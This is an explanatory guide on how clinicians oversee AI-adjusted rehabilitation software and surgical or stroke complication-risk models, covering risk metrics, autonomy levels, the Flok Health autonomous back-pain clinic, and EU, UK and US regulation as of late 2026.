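# Clinician oversight of AI-adjusted rehabilitation and predictive complication models

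## What these systems do and where a clinician can intervene

Rehabilitation helps people regain movement and independence after surgery, injury or illness. Two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) are now used in it. In AI-adjusted rehabilitation, software uses the patient's own data to change the content, difficulty, assistance or amount of therapy. For example, a robot may give a recovering arm less help, or a phone app may pick an easier exercise because the patient is in pain. A complication model estimates the probability that a patient will suffer a given harm, such as an infection, a fall or a return to hospital, within a stated time. Clinician oversight means deciding what such software may do, checking what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong.

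### Two patients

Before a 70-year-old woman with diabetes has a knee replacement, her surgeon can enter facts about her health and the planned procedure into the American College of Surgeons' public risk calculator, which estimates her risk of several complications. One is readmission, which happens to 4.8% of knee replacement patients within 30 days, according to research cited in *Comparing prediction accuracy for 30-day readmission following primary total knee arthroplasty* (2025). Infection around the new joint is rarer, at about 2%, but expensive. *Prediction Models for Periprosthetic Joint Infection* (Pourghazi, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) puts the average hospital cost of an infected knee at about $116,000. *From data to decisions* (2026) reviews other models that estimate the risk of blood clots, transfusion and death. All these models only inform the surgeon, who may delay the operation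 until the patient's diabetes is under better control, or may change nothing.

AI-adjusted rehabilitation starts once she is home. *From One-Size-Fits-All to Data-Driven Recovery* (Pagano, Dendorfer and Renkawitz, 2026) reviews 76 publications on wearable devices after hip and knee replacement. The platforms that come closest to personal rehabilitation combine motion sensing, prescribed exercises, feedback on progress and remote oversight. Patients' own ratings of their recovery commonly improve within one to three months, while walking speed, step length and symmetry after a knee replacement take roughly 13 to 24 weeks, so sensors can pick up a lag that the patient no longer notices. However, in one validation study, an Apple Watch and a Fitbit were acceptably accurate when patients walked unaided but not when they used a walker. Patients need walkers in the early weeks, when setbacks matter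 most, so software that relied on those readings would be adjusting her exercise based on inaccurate data.

The other patient is a man of 72 whose stroke has weakened his right arm. In his first days on the ward, a complication model can estimate his risk of pneumonia. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for predicting stroke-associated pneumonia* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from the records of 1,011 stroke patients aged 65 or over at a single Chinese hospital, using data on their other illnesses, laboratory results and admission assessments. A high score might prompt a nurse to check his swallowing sooner.

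Later he trains the arm on a robot. *Clinical efficacy and cortical network modulation* (2026) describes a trial in which the starting level of help depended on the patient's score on the Fugl-Meyer arm scale, which runs from 0 to 66. Patients who scored 18 to 30 received a lot of help and practised simple reaches. Those who scored 31 to 45 received moderate help with movements across several joints, and those who scored 46 or above received very little help or worked against resistance. The help decreased as the arm improved. Experienced therapists ran every session, but they could adjust the assistance only within the treatment algorithm.

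He might also try a virtual-reality form of mirror therapy, in which the image of a moving arm stands in for the weak one. *User-centered development of a personalized adaptive mirror therapy for upper-limb post-stroke rehabilitation* (2025) reports a pilot with four patients. After each block of exercises, the task became easier if performance was below 70% and harder if it was above 90%, which kept performance around 80%.

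### Acting on the body and informing a decision

Errors in the two kinds of system affect patients in different ways. A mistake in AI-adjusted rehabilitation changes the force or load on the patient, or reduces the patient's effort, often before anyone has reviewed it. *How Can Robotic Devices Help Clinicians Determine the Treatment Dose* (2025) describes a less obvious example called slacking, in which the patient lets the robot carry the arm and barely takes part. The algorithm adapts to what the patient does rather than what the patient is able to do. The session log may then show hundreds of completed movements that took the patient little effort, and a therapist has to watch the arm to notice.

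A mistaken risk score causes harm only when somebody acts on it, or fails to act because the score was low. A falsely low pneumonia estimate harms the man with the stroke if a nurse, reassured by it, listens to his chest a day late.

The two can overlap. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which a risk score triggers outreach to patients before staff have seen the score. Rehabilitation software may also forecast a patient's recovery and then use the forecast to set the coming month's therapy. A prediction used this way indirectly affects the patient's body, so it needs the same supervision as a treatment.

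### Four levels

How much a clinician can do also depends on the scale at which the software works. *Toward Intelligent Rehabilitation Program Management* (Luca, Onu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies and distinguishes four levels. The highest, the system level, covers a whole institution.

| Level | Time scale | Example | Freedom to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Seconds | An exoskeleton adjusts the patient's gait | High, within the device |
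| Session | Minutes to hours | A virtual-reality exercise becomes harder or easier | Partial |
| Programme | Weeks to months | Software redesigns the amount of therapy | Mostly advice |
| Institution | Months to years | Software prioritises patients or plans resources | Low; a human must take part |

Freedom to act shrinks as the time scale grows, and there is a practical reason for that. Nobody can approve a change that a robot makes every few seconds, so a therapist governs the robot by fixing its range beforehand and watching it work. A new plan for next month can wait a day for a signature. But the low autonomy in the bottom rows may also reflect how little anyone has built there. Luca and colleagues found measurable clinical benefits and moderate validation at the device and session levels, a small number of mostly early-stage studies at programme level, and hardly any real-world testing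 at institutional level. (They applied no formal tool for judging bias, so "moderate" is their own reading of the studies.)

Mistakes at programme level are also harder to see, because no single session looks wrong. Software that prescribes slightly too little therapy for six weeks can waste much of the period in which a stroke patient's arm was improving, whereas a robot that gives too much help with one movement spoils only that movement.

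### In the loop and on the loop

A clinician in the loop must approve, change or reject an output before it takes effect, while a clinician on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* (Oliveira, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recommends more intense exercise based on a patient's functional measurements, which the clinician has to weigh against the patient's fatigue, symptoms and goals. A clinician in the loop makes this judgement before the exercise changes, whereas a patient whose clinician is on the loop may already have started the harder exercise.

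Definitions of "on the loop" differ in ways that affect patient care. Oliveira and colleagues describe a person who monitors the system and intervenes when a preset limit is reached or an anomaly appears. Poursoltan and colleagues describe asynchronous oversight, in which the system passes on uncertain cases and staff review selected actions shortly after they happen. Review the next morning may be enough for a check-up call that the software has booked, but it can't protect a patient from a robot pulling too hard on a stiff arm. A clinical lead who hears that a product keeps clinicians "on the loop" still has to ask who is monitoring it and how fast that person can act.

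Poursoltan and colleagues describe two further arrangements. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients, but staff never see its outputs. In an automated arrangement, the software does the work and only cases that meet agreed criteria go to a clinician, roughly as in an autonomous physiotherapy clinic. They do not treat automation as the goal, and they expect many uses to keep a clinician in the loop permanently.

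Whatever the arrangement, the first chance to intervene comes before the system runs, when someone sets its limits. *Development, Usability, and Feasibility of a Pain-Stratified Smartphone-Based Home Intervention System* (2026) presents a home exercise app for frozen shoulder. The app works without live supervision, so its designers let only the patient's pain score change the exercise intensity. An average score of 7 or more out of 10 leads to low-intensity exercise, and 4 to 6 leads to medium. The designers left out the phone's measurement of shoulder movement because a patient in pain may lean the trunk to get the arm higher, and the sensor cannot fully correct for that.

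The next chance to intervene is at approval, where the design allows it. A physiotherapist signs off the new plan, or a doctor reads the alert before ordering tests. During treatment the clinician can watch, as the therapists in the stroke robot trial did, and can stop the system. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for healthcare facilities, calls for the people who oversee a high-risk system to have both the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off. Afterwards, staff can review what the software did. Poursoltan and colleagues sensibly propose judging this review by whether it finds errors while there is still time to correct them.

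Any of these safeguards can be formally in place but ineffective. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) argues that nominal oversight by a clinician is not enough if the clinician cannot reliably detect errors, receives too many outputs or has no time to question them.

### Reading a complication model's numbers

A risk score is the model's estimate for one patient, usually a probability, such as a 12% chance of a fall during this hospital stay. The alert threshold is the predicted risk above which the system flags a patient. If the threshold is 10%, the system flags a patient with a score of 12% but not one with a score of 8%.

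Choosing the threshold is a clinical decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic behind it. A team that acts at a predicted risk of *t* accepts up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms for each true one. That is nine at a threshold of 10%, nineteen at 5%, and one and a half at 40%. The threshold therefore reflects how much worse it is to miss a complication than to intervene unnecessarily. Some developers pick the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this because it assumes that the two matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine.

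*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* (2026) reports a test of a model for predicting falls on 978 hospital patients, of whom 163 fell.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the model flags. It was 0.46 here, so the model flagged about 75 of the 163 patients who fell and missed the other 88. Specificity is the share of patients without the complication whom the model does not flag. It was 0.86, so about 701 of the 815 patients who did not fall went unflagged, and the model wrongly flagged the other 114.

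Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do have, or go on to have, the complication. The model flagged about 189 people and 75 of them fell, which gives 40%. The researchers had chosen five non-fallers for every faller, and on a ward where falls are rarer the figure would be lower. (The article also gives an overall accuracy of 0.67. That does not fit, since 776 correct answers out of 978 make 0.79. The published figure is close to the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, and may be just that.)

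The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the complication above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fall study contains 163 × 815 = 132,845 pairs of one patient who fell and one who did not. Its AUROC of 0.79 means that the patient who fell had the higher score in about 105,000 of these pairs.

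Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 100 patients, about 10 of them should have the complication. A high AUROC does not guarantee good calibration, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its predictions by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk then has a predicted risk below 1%, and a surgeon who trusted that figure would choose the wrong operation.

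Researchers often grade models by AUROC. Pourghazi and colleagues call values from 0.8 up to 0.9 "excellent" and anything higher "outstanding". Van Calster and colleagues hold that no value makes a model useful, because the measure leaves out the consequences of each kind of error. Their view is the safer guide for someone who has to act on the scores, since an "excellent" model can still miss half the infections at the threshold a hospital has chosen. It can also be badly calibrated without anyone knowing. The 34 studies of joint infection that Pourghazi and colleagues examined reported calibration inconsistently, especially for machine-learning models.

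### Use in 2025 and 2026

Overall figures on AI use in hospitals are weak evidence of how widely these particular systems are used. In a survey of executives at 120 US health systems, 75% reported using at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, but the survey counted applications of any kind (*Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, Fierce Healthcare, 2026). Rehabilitation staff seem to use AI mostly for office work. *Acceptance and Use of Generative AI in Clinical Rehabilitation* (Clancy, Pletcher and colleagues, 2025) surveyed US professionals and found that those who used generative AI, the kind that writes text, used it mainly for administrative tasks.

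Researchers have published many complication models, but hospitals routinely use few of them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of machine learning-based prediction models for readmission risk* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes models for hip and knee patients as proliferating while researchers still dispute how stable their performance is. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, 2026) found 19 studies of models tested prospectively on surgical patients. Eleven of these concerned a single commercial product that warns of low blood pressure during an operation, and its manufacturer had funded most of those eleven. Accuracy was often high, but only a few of the models had entered routine use.

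*Artificial intelligence in personalized rehabilitation* (Attoh-Mensah, Boujut and colleagues, 2025) describes most therapy applications as early-stage or proof-of-concept. Much of the work it reviewed tested ChatGPT versions 3.5 to 4, which reached only about 70% on specific treatment plans. Those versions are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. Digital rehabilitation after knee replacement has spread further. *Effectiveness of Digital Health Interventions on Rehabilitation Outcomes* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes its use as growing, although it remains unclear which form works best. Pagano and colleagues found it generally no worse than conventional rehabilitation, but most of that evidence concerns platforms that guide and monitor patients. They judged the evidence for fully adaptive programmes still limited.

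## Deciding what the AI may change without a clinician

Software that decides when a patient no longer needs physiotherapy has far more authority than software that adds two repetitions to a knee exercise. One product can do both, so a clinical lead who approves the product as a whole may let it make discharge decisions when they had considered only small exercise changes.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, avoid this by assigning authority to each pairing of a task and an action, in the setting where staff will use the software. Their scale runs from A0 to A4. Software at A0 supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action, such as a new exercise plan ready to send, and a clinician must authorise each one. At A3 it acts within set bounds without case-by-case authorisation, and at A4 it manages and adapts care over time.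 The step from A2 to A3 matters most for patients, because from A3 onward nobody has to review a plan before it takes effect. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, so a product may stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

### Testing one decision at a time

The lead can begin by listing everything the software can change and, beside each item, the worst credible error for the frailest patient who will use it. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that proven competence is necessary but not enough for AI that acts on the body. They say that how much a system may do should also depend on whether staff could recover from its credible failures. The tests are whether the harm has an upper limit, whether anyone would detect the failure, whether they could interrupt it, and whether clinicians could reverse or treat its effects.

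What the AI may change without a clinician depends mostly on whether an error can be corrected before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose harm becomes permanent after *h* days, someone notices the error after *n* days, and a clinician acts *r* days later. The patient is safe only if *n* + *r* is smaller than *h*. If an exercise takes ten days to injure a tendon, a service that phones the patient every week and acts the same day is quick enough, but a weekly questionnaire that waits four days to be read is too slow, because the delay can reach 11 days. When a robot pulls on a stiff shoulder, *h* is a second or two, so only a force limit inside the machine or a therapist with a hand on the stop button is fast enough.

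*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* calls the remaining chance of correction the recovery margin and divides it into three reserves. Biological reserve is whether the patient's body still permits correction. Operational reserve is whether staff can check on the patient, reach them and help in time. Epistemic reserve is whether there is still enough reliable information to see that something is wrong. A healthy man exercising at home over a holiday weekend has plenty of biological reserve but almost no operational reserve.

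Liu and Liu want hospitals to test the whole chain from sensor to decision to movement. A sensible exercise rule can still harm a woman who uses a walker if her watch miscounts her steps.

*Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that services define three levels of response before launch. The software releases some recommendations with standard safeguards, and a clinician or exercise professional confirms others. The rest trigger escalation, which can mean a call, a video consultation, a referral or a pause in the programme.

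Release suits a decision whose worst credible error is minor, or one where somebody would notice, stop and undo the error in time. Confirmation suits a decision whose errors are serious or hard to see, provided that the person confirming has the information and time to catch them. Escalation is for signs that something is wrong with the patient. Passing one test does not make up for failing another, since a movement that is easy to stop may still be impossible to undo. If nobody could catch a serious error in time, confirmation will not help. In Liu and Liu's worked example, a machine repositions a patient, and if it fails the recovery tests, they call for a tighter limit, a redesign or a refusal.

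The right level also depends on the patient, and a change that the software could safely release one day may need escalation the next. Pan and colleagues give the example of an older adult with high blood pressure who uses a strength-training app. When the day's reading is above the service's limit, the app should offer a gentler session, explain why, and direct the user to a clinician if warning symptoms appear.

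Finally, the lead records the permission, its limits and the conditions under which it lapses. Liu and Liu call this record an automation scope of practice and pair it with a safety case, which links the permission to local evidence and the remaining risks. If a sensor fails or the usual reviewer goes on leave, the permission drops a level or stops.

Nobody has yet shown that any of this makes patients safer. Pan and colleagues drew their proposals from 37 sources without formally rating the risk of bias, and both of Liu and Liu's articles are viewpoints that call for testing. The questions are still worth asking, but a lead should not treat the answers as a score.

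### Four decisions

The answers below rest on clinical reasoning and not on trials.

| Decision | Worst credible error | Would anyone notice? | Can someone stop it? | Can clinicians undo it? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two repetitions | A sore or swollen joint | The patient, within a day or so | Yes, the patient can | Yes, usually within days | Release, with a cap |
| Raise robot assistance | Force on a painful shoulder, or weeks of passive practice | Pain, usually; passive practice, often not | Yes, if a therapist is present | Lost weeks of recovery may not return | Release within a set range; confirm a lasting rise |
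| Allow full weight on a healing fracture | The bone or the metalwork shifts | Perhaps only on an X-ray | Often too late | Perhaps only by surgery | A clinician decides; software may advise |
| Discharge | A missed disease, or a recovery that stalls | Often nobody | Only while contact continues | Only if the patient can return quickly | Release or confirm, depending on the condition and the way back |

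Software that adds two repetitions at each of three sessions a week takes a patient from 10 repetitions to 34 in four weeks, even though each increase looks trivial on its own. The lead should therefore cap the total as well as each increase, and send anything above a cap to a physiotherapist.

Extra help from a robot encourages the patient to slack, even though it can seem cautious, and a therapist may miss the slacking in the session log. One remedy is for the robot to withdraw its help for a few movements in each session and record what the arm does alone. Liu and Liu want human control placed where intervention can still affect the outcome, which for a robot means the preset range of force and the stop button. The therapist should confirm any increase in help that persists from one session to the next, because the patient may be in pain or getting worse, and the therapist has a day or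 more to find out.

Allowing full weight on a healing fracture does badly on nearly every test for what the AI may change alone. A patient with nerve damage from diabetes may not feel the bone move. The safe load depends on the type of fracture, how the surgeon fixed it and what the latest X-ray shows. A rehabilitation app may have none of this information, so a clinician looking at the X-ray should decide. The decision should come within a day or two, not at the next clinic in six weeks, because an older patient who stays off the leg longer than necessary loses muscle and fitness.

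Discharge involves no force, but its errors are unusually hard to see. A patient whom the software wrongly discharges drops out of the data, so their record looks the same as that of someone who recovered. Whether anyone can reverse the mistake depends more on the service than on the software. A patient with ordinary back pain loses little if they can reopen the app the next day, but loses four months if they must join an 18-week queue. Even a few weeks may matter to a patient whose arm is still improving after a stroke, so a therapist should confirm that patient's discharge.

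### Should a clinician have to approve every change?

Software works only from data that someone has entered or a sensor has measured. That data may not show that a patient's husband died last week, or that she would accept more pain now to walk at a wedding in June. A physiotherapist can also press on a swollen calf, test a reflex, or feel whether a knee is stiff or the patient is guarding it. These are good reasons for a clinician to see or speak to the patient, but much weaker reasons to require someone to approve each output from a screen, because that person sees roughly the same data the software used.

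Accountability is a separate argument. Pan and colleagues hold that professionals remain responsible for judging whether a recommendation fits the patient's diagnosis, symptoms and goals. But a clinician's signature can shift blame onto someone who had no real chance of preventing the harm. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, warns of clinicians becoming a "liability sink" and argues that they should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. Professional bodies are still working out who should be accountable. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association issued a framework on the question in October 2026. Under an earlier framework from the association, described in *AMA* (Bruce, 2026), AI must earn clinical authority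 through evidence.

The first argument against compulsory approval is the length of the waiting list. NHS Lothian's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (2024) reported that more than 300,000 people in the UK were waiting for physiotherapy, about a quarter of them for over three months. While they wait, they have no clinician overseeing their rehabilitation. Approving changes also takes clinicians' time away from other patients. If 2,500 people each had one plan change a week and a reviewer spent three minutes on each, the service would need 125 hours of review every week, which is more than three full-time physiotherapists could provide.

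Clinicians also differ from one another. Two physiotherapists may progress the same knee at different speeds for reasons that have more to do with their training, or with how busy the clinic is, than with the knee. Software treats identical inputs alike, so a service can correct a faulty rule once for everyone. (Until it does, of course, the faulty rule applies to everyone.)

A tired reviewer with a long list tends to accept what the AI proposes, and the review then delays the patient's care without protecting the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law that tries to exclude such reviews. The draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has judged the specific output against the patient's case before the patient receives that output.

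Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, proposes that software prepare low-risk, routine work under clinicians' supervision, and that the design deliberately slow clinicians down at high-risk points. For rehabilitation, this seems better than requiring clinicians to approve every change, because a physiotherapist who has to sign off every extra repetition has less attention left for serious problems such as a fracture.

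### Flok Health

Flok Health, a company based in Cambridge, England, runs a back-pain clinic through a phone app. The patient answers questions about the pain, and the app responds with recorded clips of a physiotherapist, so an appointment feels like a video call. *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (Smith-Garrett, 2026) lists exercise, coaching, education and mindfulness-based therapy among the clinic's treatments.

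*AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (Digital Health, October 2025) reported that Flok had obtained Class IIa clearance under EU medical device rules, which sort devices by risk from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). The clearance lets Flok's software make diagnostic decisions and take a patient from first assessment to discharge without human supervision. According to the company, no other AI system in the UK or Europe had received approval to do this.

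Flok's software first decides whether it can safely treat the patient. If so, the patient has weekly video appointments with the software. A Flok clinician also assesses patients with more complex symptoms, and either clears them for digital treatment or sends them to another NHS service. If a patient gives confusing or alarming answers during treatment, a physiotherapist is alerted and phones them, according to BBC's *AI physio app halves wait list for back pain treatment*. Patients and physiotherapists can also message each other. In Pan and colleagues' terms, Flok releases most decisions, escalates most of the others, and holds few for confirmation.

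The danger in this design is that triage may miss a serious condition in a patient whose answers look ordinary, and then no alert goes out. Back pain occasionally comes from a tumour, an infection or compressed nerves at the base of the spine. According to Edinburgh BioQuarter's *AI Physio Pathway*, Flok checked its triage in early trials by following up patients it had directed to other services, and as far as the company knew, no warning signs had been missed. But the system had already recognised those patients as unsuitable, and any missed cases would be among the people it went on to treat.

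The numbers were also small for so rare an event. More than 1,000 NHS staff with back pain referred themselves to the 2023 pilots. Even if Flok had followed up 1,000 patients completely and found no missed case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. (When an event has not occurred in *n* patients, 3/*n* is the approximate upper end of the 95% confidence interval.)

The first large English pilot ran for 12 weeks between February and June 2025 at Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust. Digital Health's *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list* reports that more than 2,500 patients used the app and that the waiting list for back pain fell by 55%. Waits for all muscle, bone and joint treatment fell by 44%, from 18 weeks to less than 10. The BBC adds that 98% of patients were assessed, treated and discharged in the digital clinic, while the other 2%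 requested or needed a face-to-face referral. Eighty per cent rated the app at least as good as face-to-face care.

The company also says the pilot saved 856 hours of clinician time a month, according to Health Tech World's *England's first AI-run NHS physio clinic halves back pain waiting list*. Over three months, that is about 2,570 hours, or roughly an hour per patient. The figure is probably an estimate of the time these patients' appointments would otherwise have taken.

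The trust has good reason to be pleased with shorter waits, but it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the app, because the pilot had no comparison group and the trust held "superclinics" and community assessment days during the same 12 weeks. The length of the waiting list also measures access rather than recovery, since a patient who starts on the app leaves the list whether or not their back improves. The pilot is weak evidence about diagnosis without supervision because it ended before the Class IIa clearance and apparently used what Digital Health calls Flok's previous Class I technology.

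GIRFT (Getting It Right First Time), the NHS improvement programme that partnered the Cambridgeshire pilot, ran a wider scheme for back, joint and muscle problems. Waiting lists fell by 20% in the 17 areas that took part and did not change significantly in the other 25. This comparison rules out a general fall in waiting lists as the explanation. It doesn't isolate the effect of an app either, because areas that join such a scheme may differ from those that stay out, and the scheme combined digital tools with one-day clinics. A better evaluation of Flok could start by comparing the trust's waiting list with its neighbours' lists over the same 12 weeks.

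By February 2026 the service had spread to 11 NHS regions and covered more than 2.4 million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions* (2026). That appears to be the number of people who could use it, which is far larger than the number who have. The company reports an average gain of 6.16 points on the MSK-HQ, a questionnaire about muscle and joint health, and counts any gain above 5 as clinically significant. Again there is no comparison group, and many patients would have improved anyway, since people tend to seek help when their backs hurt most.

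In Scotland, however, NHS Lothian's *Freedom of Information* (2026) describes an eight-month pilot of Flok, from July 2024 to April 2025, and NHS Lothian's *Musculoskeletal Physiotherapy* lists it as closed to new patients. Edinburgh BioQuarter's page promised an evaluation of its safety, effectiveness, costs and patient outcomes. A clinical lead considering Flok should ask for that evaluation.

Uncomplicated back pain is about the most favourable case for this much delegation. Ash James of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy told the BBC that most people can manage it with some support, but also insisted on human oversight. Flok hopes to extend the service to hips, knees, shoulders and pelvic health, subject to further clearances. Each would need its own tests, because a knee that has just had an operation, for example, can go wrong in ways that an ordinary sore back cannot.

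### What regulators and professional bodies require in late 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output, so a medical system with a clinician on the loop could comply.

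Article 14 also does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postponed the obligations in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

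The rules may change again before 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a separate proposal to make medical device law the main set of rules for AI-enabled devices. A European Parliament committee has approved it with changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Existing device law and a hospital's duty to its patients still apply.

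The UK is earlier in the process. A National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations in September 2026. They include staged rollout, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports that the Commission wants oversight of systems that make autonomous decisions to "mirror" the way health professionals are assessed. That would suit the approach of granting AI authority decision by decision, as a junior physiotherapist gains it. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports evidence from more than 12,000 people and broad public support for AI, provided there is meaningful human oversight.

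In October the government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations, according to the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (2026). This commits ministers to a direction but does not by itself place a new legal duty on physiotherapists.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's 2026 guidance on decision-support software covers which products the agency regulates as devices, not how to supervise them on a ward. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, regulation depends on the intended use, the intended user, and whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Functions aimed at patients or their carers may receive closer scrutiny, so a manufacturer that removes the clinician from an exercise programme may face more regulation.

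States regulate professional practice, and their proposals differ. Utah's draft, which its drafters call "not set in stone", is for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft defines an assistive system as one that takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, while a directive system may act within a written protocol and be reviewed afterwards. Software that treats patients without such review is an integrated autonomous system. A rehabilitation robot working within a therapist's written limits would probably be directive, and Flok's clinic would probably be autonomous.

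Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a more permissive model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. The bill would let states license companies whose AI treats patients without supervision of each case. A company would automatically receive a provisional licence if the state did not decide within 90 days. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

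State boards regulate US physical therapists, and their federation, FSBPT, has put AI on the programme of its recent forums. The 2026 materials include *A Data Scientist Walks into a PT Clinic*, and a 2025 article discusses the challenges for licensing boards. Neither sets rules. A therapist's duties still come from the state's practice act, so a clinical lead with staff in several states has to check each state's act.

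World Physiotherapy, which represents 600,000 physiotherapists through 129 national and regional bodies, developed eight principles for using AI after a summit in Taipei in October 2026. Its *Responsible use of AI in physiotherapy* lists accountability, transparency and professional capability among their subjects. The principles do not require anyone to adopt AI, and member organisations may adapt them to local law. Employers and national regulators still decide who must approve a change to a patient's exercises.

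## Supervising a programme that adjusts therapy

Once a clinical lead has let software change an exercise within limits, a therapist has to choose those limits for each patient and check that the changes are helping. The therapist doesn't need to read the code, but does need to know what the software measures, what it changes in response, and what result it steers towards.

### Success-rate rules

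The simplest programmes use a rule that a therapist could work out on paper, such as this one:

next difficulty = current difficulty + 10 × (success rate − 0.7)

Suppose a stroke patient is practising reaching. If 70% of the reaches succeed, the bracket equals zero and the difficulty stays the same. If 90% succeed, the difficulty rises by 2. A patient who starts at 50 and keeps scoring 90% goes to 52, 54 and 56 over three sessions. With a cap of 55, the difficulty stops at 55 in the third session and stays there until the therapist raises the cap.

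The numbers in the rule are clinical choices. The 0.7 is the target success rate, and the 10 controls how fast the difficulty changes. With these values, the difficulty can rise by at most 3 points in a session but fall by as much as 7. This is cautious, but one bad day can take several sessions to reverse. A session with 20% success lowers the difficulty by 5 points, and the patient then needs three sessions at 90% to regain them.

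Other programmes adjust therapy in steps, as the mirror therapy for stroke patients did. *Protocol for visual-acoustic intervention with service delivery in-person and via telepractice (VISIT)* describes a speech therapy trial with a similar rule: the task gets harder after a score of 80% or more in ten attempts and easier after 50% or less. Because ten attempts is a small sample, someone whose true success rate is 70% will get eight or more right by chance in about 38% of blocks, so a single step up is poor evidence of progress.

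A clinician scores each attempt in that trial, whereas in a home programme a camera often scores the movements and the patient supplies the other information. *Application of Deep Learning-Based Markerless Pose Estimation in a 3D Exergame System* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a laptop game for people with knee arthritis. The patient first does as many squats, side lunges and leg raises as possible with pain no higher than 2 out of 10, and the software uses the results to set the starting targets. After each set the patient enters a pain score, which takes priority over performance.

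One step up in the lunge game adds a repetition, speeds up the game, changes the rest period and moves the target 10 cm further out. The starting target was already the widest lunge the patient could do within the pain limit, so even the first increase puts the target beyond that distance. The prototype has no numerical upper or lower limits. A therapist can type in different values, but the automatic adjustment then continues from those values, so a prescription of eight repetitions can become nine in the next set. A therapist who wants eight to be the maximum needs a product with a separate setting for it.

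### Robots that assist as needed

An assist-as-needed robot adjusts how much it helps rather than the task. In *Variants of active assist robotic therapy*, Farrens, Reinsdorf and colleagues (2025) used one to train the fingers of 46 people whose strokes had occurred more than six months earlier. Participants played video games by bending and straightening their fingers. For those who received physical help, the robot increased it by one step after each miss and reduced it by a quarter of a step after each hit.

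The level of help stabilises when increases after failures balance decreases after successes. If *p* is the success rate, this happens when (1 − *p*) × 1 = *p* × ¼, so *p* = 0.8. A therapist who wanted 90% success would need each success to lower the help by a ninth of a step.

The robot helped only after the participant had started the movement with a force of at least 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple. The researchers adjusted the level of help in the first session of each week and kept it fixed for the rest of the week. If it had kept adjusting, a participant who tried less would miss more and receive more help, which would make it easier to try even less.

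People of very different ability all reached about 80% success because the algorithm holds the rate there, so a therapist can't use the success rate to judge whether a patient is recovering. The useful measures are how much help the patient needs to reach 80% and how well the patient does with the help turned off. Farrens and colleagues measured unassisted performance at the start of the third session. *An adaptive hand exoskeleton rehabilitation training system* reports a similar pattern in 24 stroke patients. Their overall performance score levelled off in the third week, around its target of 0.7 to 0.8, while the robot's help fell from week to week and the games became harder.

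The 80% target came from research on motivation. In an earlier trial by the same group, participants were more motivated at 80% success than at 50%. This does not show that 80% is best for recovery. A therapist can reasonably choose a lower target for someone who enjoys a challenge.

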